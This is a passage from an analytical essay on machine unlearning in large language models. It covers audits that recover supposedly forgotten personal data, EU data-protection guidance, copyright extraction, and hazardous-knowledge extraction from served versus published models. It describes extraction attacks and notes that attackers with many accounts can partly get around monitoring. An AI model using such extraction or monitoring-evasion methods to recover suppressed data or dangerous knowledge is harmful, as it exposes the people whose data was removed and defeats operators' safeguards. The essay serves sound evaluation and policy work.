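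Recent work suggests that current methods would often fail the extraction half of the test. For *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, a blood type, a postcode and a nine-digit social insurance number. They fine-tuned models of seven and eight billion parameters to memorise these facts, then made the models unlearn some of them. Their auditor could read the model's output probabilities and knew the unlearning method and the format of each fact, but not the answers.

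The table shows results for the seven-billion-parameter model after it was trained to refuse questions about the forgotten facts. An error of 0 means the auditor recovered everything.

| Fact | Error, ordinary questions | Error, audit |
|---|---|---|
| Year of birth | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| Blood type | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Postcode | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Social insurance number | 0.53 | 0.33 |

Guessing randomly among the eight blood types would give an error of 0.875, so the model seemed to know almost nothing about them when asked ordinary questions. The error for years is the distance from the true year divided by 20, so an error of 0.03 means the audit was off by about seven months on average.

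The most striking result comes from gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's other answers. Asked for a postcode, this model produced nonsense, yet the audit recovered nearly 97% of the characters in the "forgotten" postcodes. The test covered only five people. The researchers also audited a control retrained without the forgotten facts. Its error did not change for postcodes and insurance numbers, and fluctuated around chance level for the other two. This is good evidence that the recovered facts came from the weights.

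NPO resisted the same audit much better, though a wider search still came closer to the true postcodes than random guessing did. Gradient difference failed the audit, even though Deeb and Roger's fine-tuning attack had recovered few invented birthdays from models unlearned with that method. The models and settings differed, but the contrast supports the EDPB's warning that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks it includes.

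The audit needs no further training, so it is plausibly a means "reasonably likely to be used" by someone who has the weights. Users of a service that returns only text could not run it.

The law may soon change. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) are a draft, open for comment until 30 October. According to Mondaq's legal commentary *The EDPB’s Anonymisation Standard*, the draft keeps "insignificant" as the threshold and allows the same data to be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. The European Commission has proposed a related change to the GDPR itself. Under that proposal, according to National Law Review's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026), information would not be personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient could. The EDPB and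 the European Data Protection Supervisor object that this narrows the definition further than the EU's Court of Justice has.

On 21 October the member states agreed their own position on the data-law package, which Rudl (2026) describes in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* as weakening data protection and releasing personal data for AI training. If the Commission's wording became law, a company that publishes a model could argue that what other people extract from it does not make the model personal data in the company's hands. The extraction test would then cover fewer attackers.

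### Copyright

Most people who receive a copied passage from a chatbot are ordinary users. If the harm is that they read the copy instead of buying the book, that harm grows with the number and length of the copies, so an average over real use is the right measure.

A litigant in a copyright case, such as the New York Times, which has sued OpenAI and Microsoft, claiming that they trained models on its articles, can pick the texts, send as many prompts as she likes and keep the best results. She also has the original, so she recognises a copy at once, whereas an attacker looking for a birth city has to work out which answer is right. If a model reproduced one passage in 10,000, its average score would be close to zero, but a litigant who ran an automated search over 100,000 passages would find about ten copies to use as evidence. If the copied passages were long, she would hardly need to compare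 the model with one that wasn't trained on them to rule out chance.

For copyrighted text, Shankar and colleagues assume an attacker who can only send queries, and they consider suppression a sufficient defence under standard conditions. This fits ordinary users well, but not litigants, who don't work under standard conditions.

In a copyright case, the rate of copying in normal use helps show how much damage the rights holder suffered, and a company can fairly object that the litigant's prompts are unlike its customers'. A successful extraction shows that the model kept the text. If a court holds that text stored in the weights is itself a copy, filtering the output doesn't help the company, and the rights holder can demand removal. If only the output counts as a copy, good suppression may be enough.

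### Dangerous knowledge

Few people try to extract knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, but one success could be catastrophic. The expected harm is roughly the number of attackers, times the chance that each succeeds, times the harm from each success. Ordinary users barely affect it. A safeguard that stops nine out of ten attackers cuts the expected harm tenfold, but would fail a strict worst-case standard. The worst-case leak is therefore useful to measure but a poor pass/fail test on its own.

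Each attacker's chance of success depends on whether the model is behind a service. Suppose that a company's monitoring catches each probing prompt with a probability of 1%, independently of the others, and that the company closes the account when it catches one. An attacker would have a 37% chance of sending 100 prompts unnoticed and almost no chance of sending 3,000. With 100 prompts, the search that asks each of A's wordings three times covers only 33 of the 1,000 wordings, so it finds the bad one about 3% of the time. Monitoring in effect limits the number of prompts an attacker can send, though an attacker with many accounts could get around some of that limit.

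Once a company publishes the weights, it can't monitor prompts, stop attackers from fine-tuning the model, or withdraw downloaded copies. Only one attacker has to succeed, because he can publish the restored model for everyone else. If 1,000 people try and each has an independent 1% chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is above 99.99%.

Two reviews give nearly opposite advice, and whether a model is public partly explains why. Shankar and colleagues say that hazardous knowledge requires true forgetting, meaning that the unlearned model is equivalent to one retrained without the forget set. For personal data, they ask only that unlearning weaken the traces in the model's internal states. Ren and colleagues suggest that data-protection law may require removal, while suppressing the output may be enough for harmful knowledge.

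The first review assumes that attackers seeking hazardous knowledge may have the model's weights. The second review's advice suits a service whose operator controls every reply. Both reviews group uses by subject, but the attacker's access to the model matters more. For personal data in public models, the EDPB's opinion supports the stricter standard. For hazardous knowledge in public models, filtering the data before training has the best evidence so far.

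### Untraining and unlearning

In April 2026 Triantafillou and colleagues proposed separate names for the two goals distinguished at the start: "untraining" for undoing the effect of particular examples, and "unlearning" for removing the whole concept they represent. They class privacy requests and the removal of copyrighted passages as untraining. Under unlearning they include the removal of dangerous knowledge, artistic styles and backdoors (responses to a hidden trigger that an attacker has planted through the training data).

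The formal definition of untraining extends certified removal from one record to a set of records, so it is a worst-case standard. A model fails if it shows either more or less knowledge than the control. Membership tests and security games are suitable ways to test this, with the score taken from the worst-protected record.

For dangerous knowledge, the standard only needs to limit how much more the unlearned model knows than the control. A model that knows less virology than the control may be less useful, but it is not more dangerous. The natural test is the earlier rule that no attack in the class may do better on the unlearned model than on the control by more than τ. Triantafillou and colleagues leave open how to measure closeness for unlearning, so their definition could accommodate this one-sided test.

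Differential privacy illustrates the difference between untraining and unlearning. A model trained with differential privacy already meets the untraining goal for any one record, but unlearning a subject it has learned well would change it substantially. The guarantee is weaker for groups of records, because a bound of ε for one record becomes kε for k records. If a person has 50 records in the training data and ε is 0.1, the bound for all 50 is 5. At that level, an adversary could in principle tell the model from the control 99% of the time.

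Classing privacy as untraining fits the request better than it fits the legal test. In the earlier example of the novelist's biography, a perfectly untrained model can still name a birth city that another text reveals. A regulator who applies the EDPB's test asks whether anyone can obtain the city from the model, regardless of which text it came from. Novels raise the same difficulty because reviews and fan sites quote them. In both cases, the forget set has to include every text that contains the fact or passage.

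Triantafillou and colleagues answer two objections to new terms. The first is that some researchers already use "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning". They reply that these labels leave it unclear whether they describe the method or the outcome. The second is that each paper could state its own problem, and they reply that shared terms make results easier to compare. The second objection seems stronger than the reply, because a claim that names its target and its control is clear under either name.

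### Suppression or removal

Some hold that suppression, with filters and monitoring, is enough. They can argue that harm comes from a model's outputs, and that an operator can update a filter the same day someone finds a way around it. Shumailov and colleagues argued that filters are necessary even after removal, because a prompt can supply what the model lacks. Shankar and colleagues found that no method they reviewed achieves true forgetting, so a developer who insists on it may have to retrain the model or do nothing.

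Others would say that a model has forgotten information only when that information is gone from its weights. Hu and colleagues note that methods which change only the prompt or the way the program picks tokens leave the original weights in place, so anyone who has them can recover the information immediately. A promise of forgetting based on a filter therefore holds only while the company controls its files, which employees, thieves or later buyers of the company may get hold of. Shankar and colleagues argue that a model cannot be secured unless it can forget.

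The choice of standard depends mainly on whether an attacker could plausibly obtain the weights. For a service with good security, the evidence supports suppression with monitoring, both for copied text in normal use and for some dangerous knowledge. For a published model, it supports this approach for neither. The dispute over whether to call suppression "forgetting" is separate. Someone can think suppression is adequate for a chatbot and still object to the company telling users that their data are gone. That objection is right, and the company can easily meet it by saying that it has suppressed the data.

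### What a claim of forgetting should state

A claim of forgetting should include its target, control, attacker class, budget and result. The table lists these for model B when it is accessed through a service.

| Part | Claim about model B |
|---|---|
| Target | The author's birth city, in any wording; the model should keep what it knows about other authors |
| Control | A model trained the same way, without any text about the author |
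| Attacker class | Anyone who can send prompts and read the replies, but cannot see the probabilities, internal states or weights |
| Budget | One answer |
| Result | B names the city 2% of the time and the control 0.2% |

With a budget of 1,000 answers, however, the attacker would single out the right city almost every time with B and about once in 500 times with the control. The results for both budgets are true, so the developer should justify the chosen budget by what people could realistically do, or report results for several budgets.

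Thaker and colleagues asked unlearning researchers for explicit threat models in 2024, and the EDPB now says that a company's documentation should ideally include one. It also wants reports of who tested the model, when, how and how thoroughly. If a regulator cannot confirm from the documents that the measures worked, it may find that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. The law therefore leaves the company, not the person who asked for deletion, with the difficulty of proving that no attack works.

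Hu and colleagues suggest reporting both the error on ordinary questions, α, and the error after the best audit so far, β. When refusal training was used to unlearn years of birth, α was 0.82 and β was 0.03. The gap shows how much the ordinary test missed. Since β can only fall as people find better attacks, the claim should include a date.

She should also state when the claim no longer applies. If the developer of B publishes the weights, the attacker class changes, and she needs a new claim based on fine-tuning and probability audits of both B and the control.
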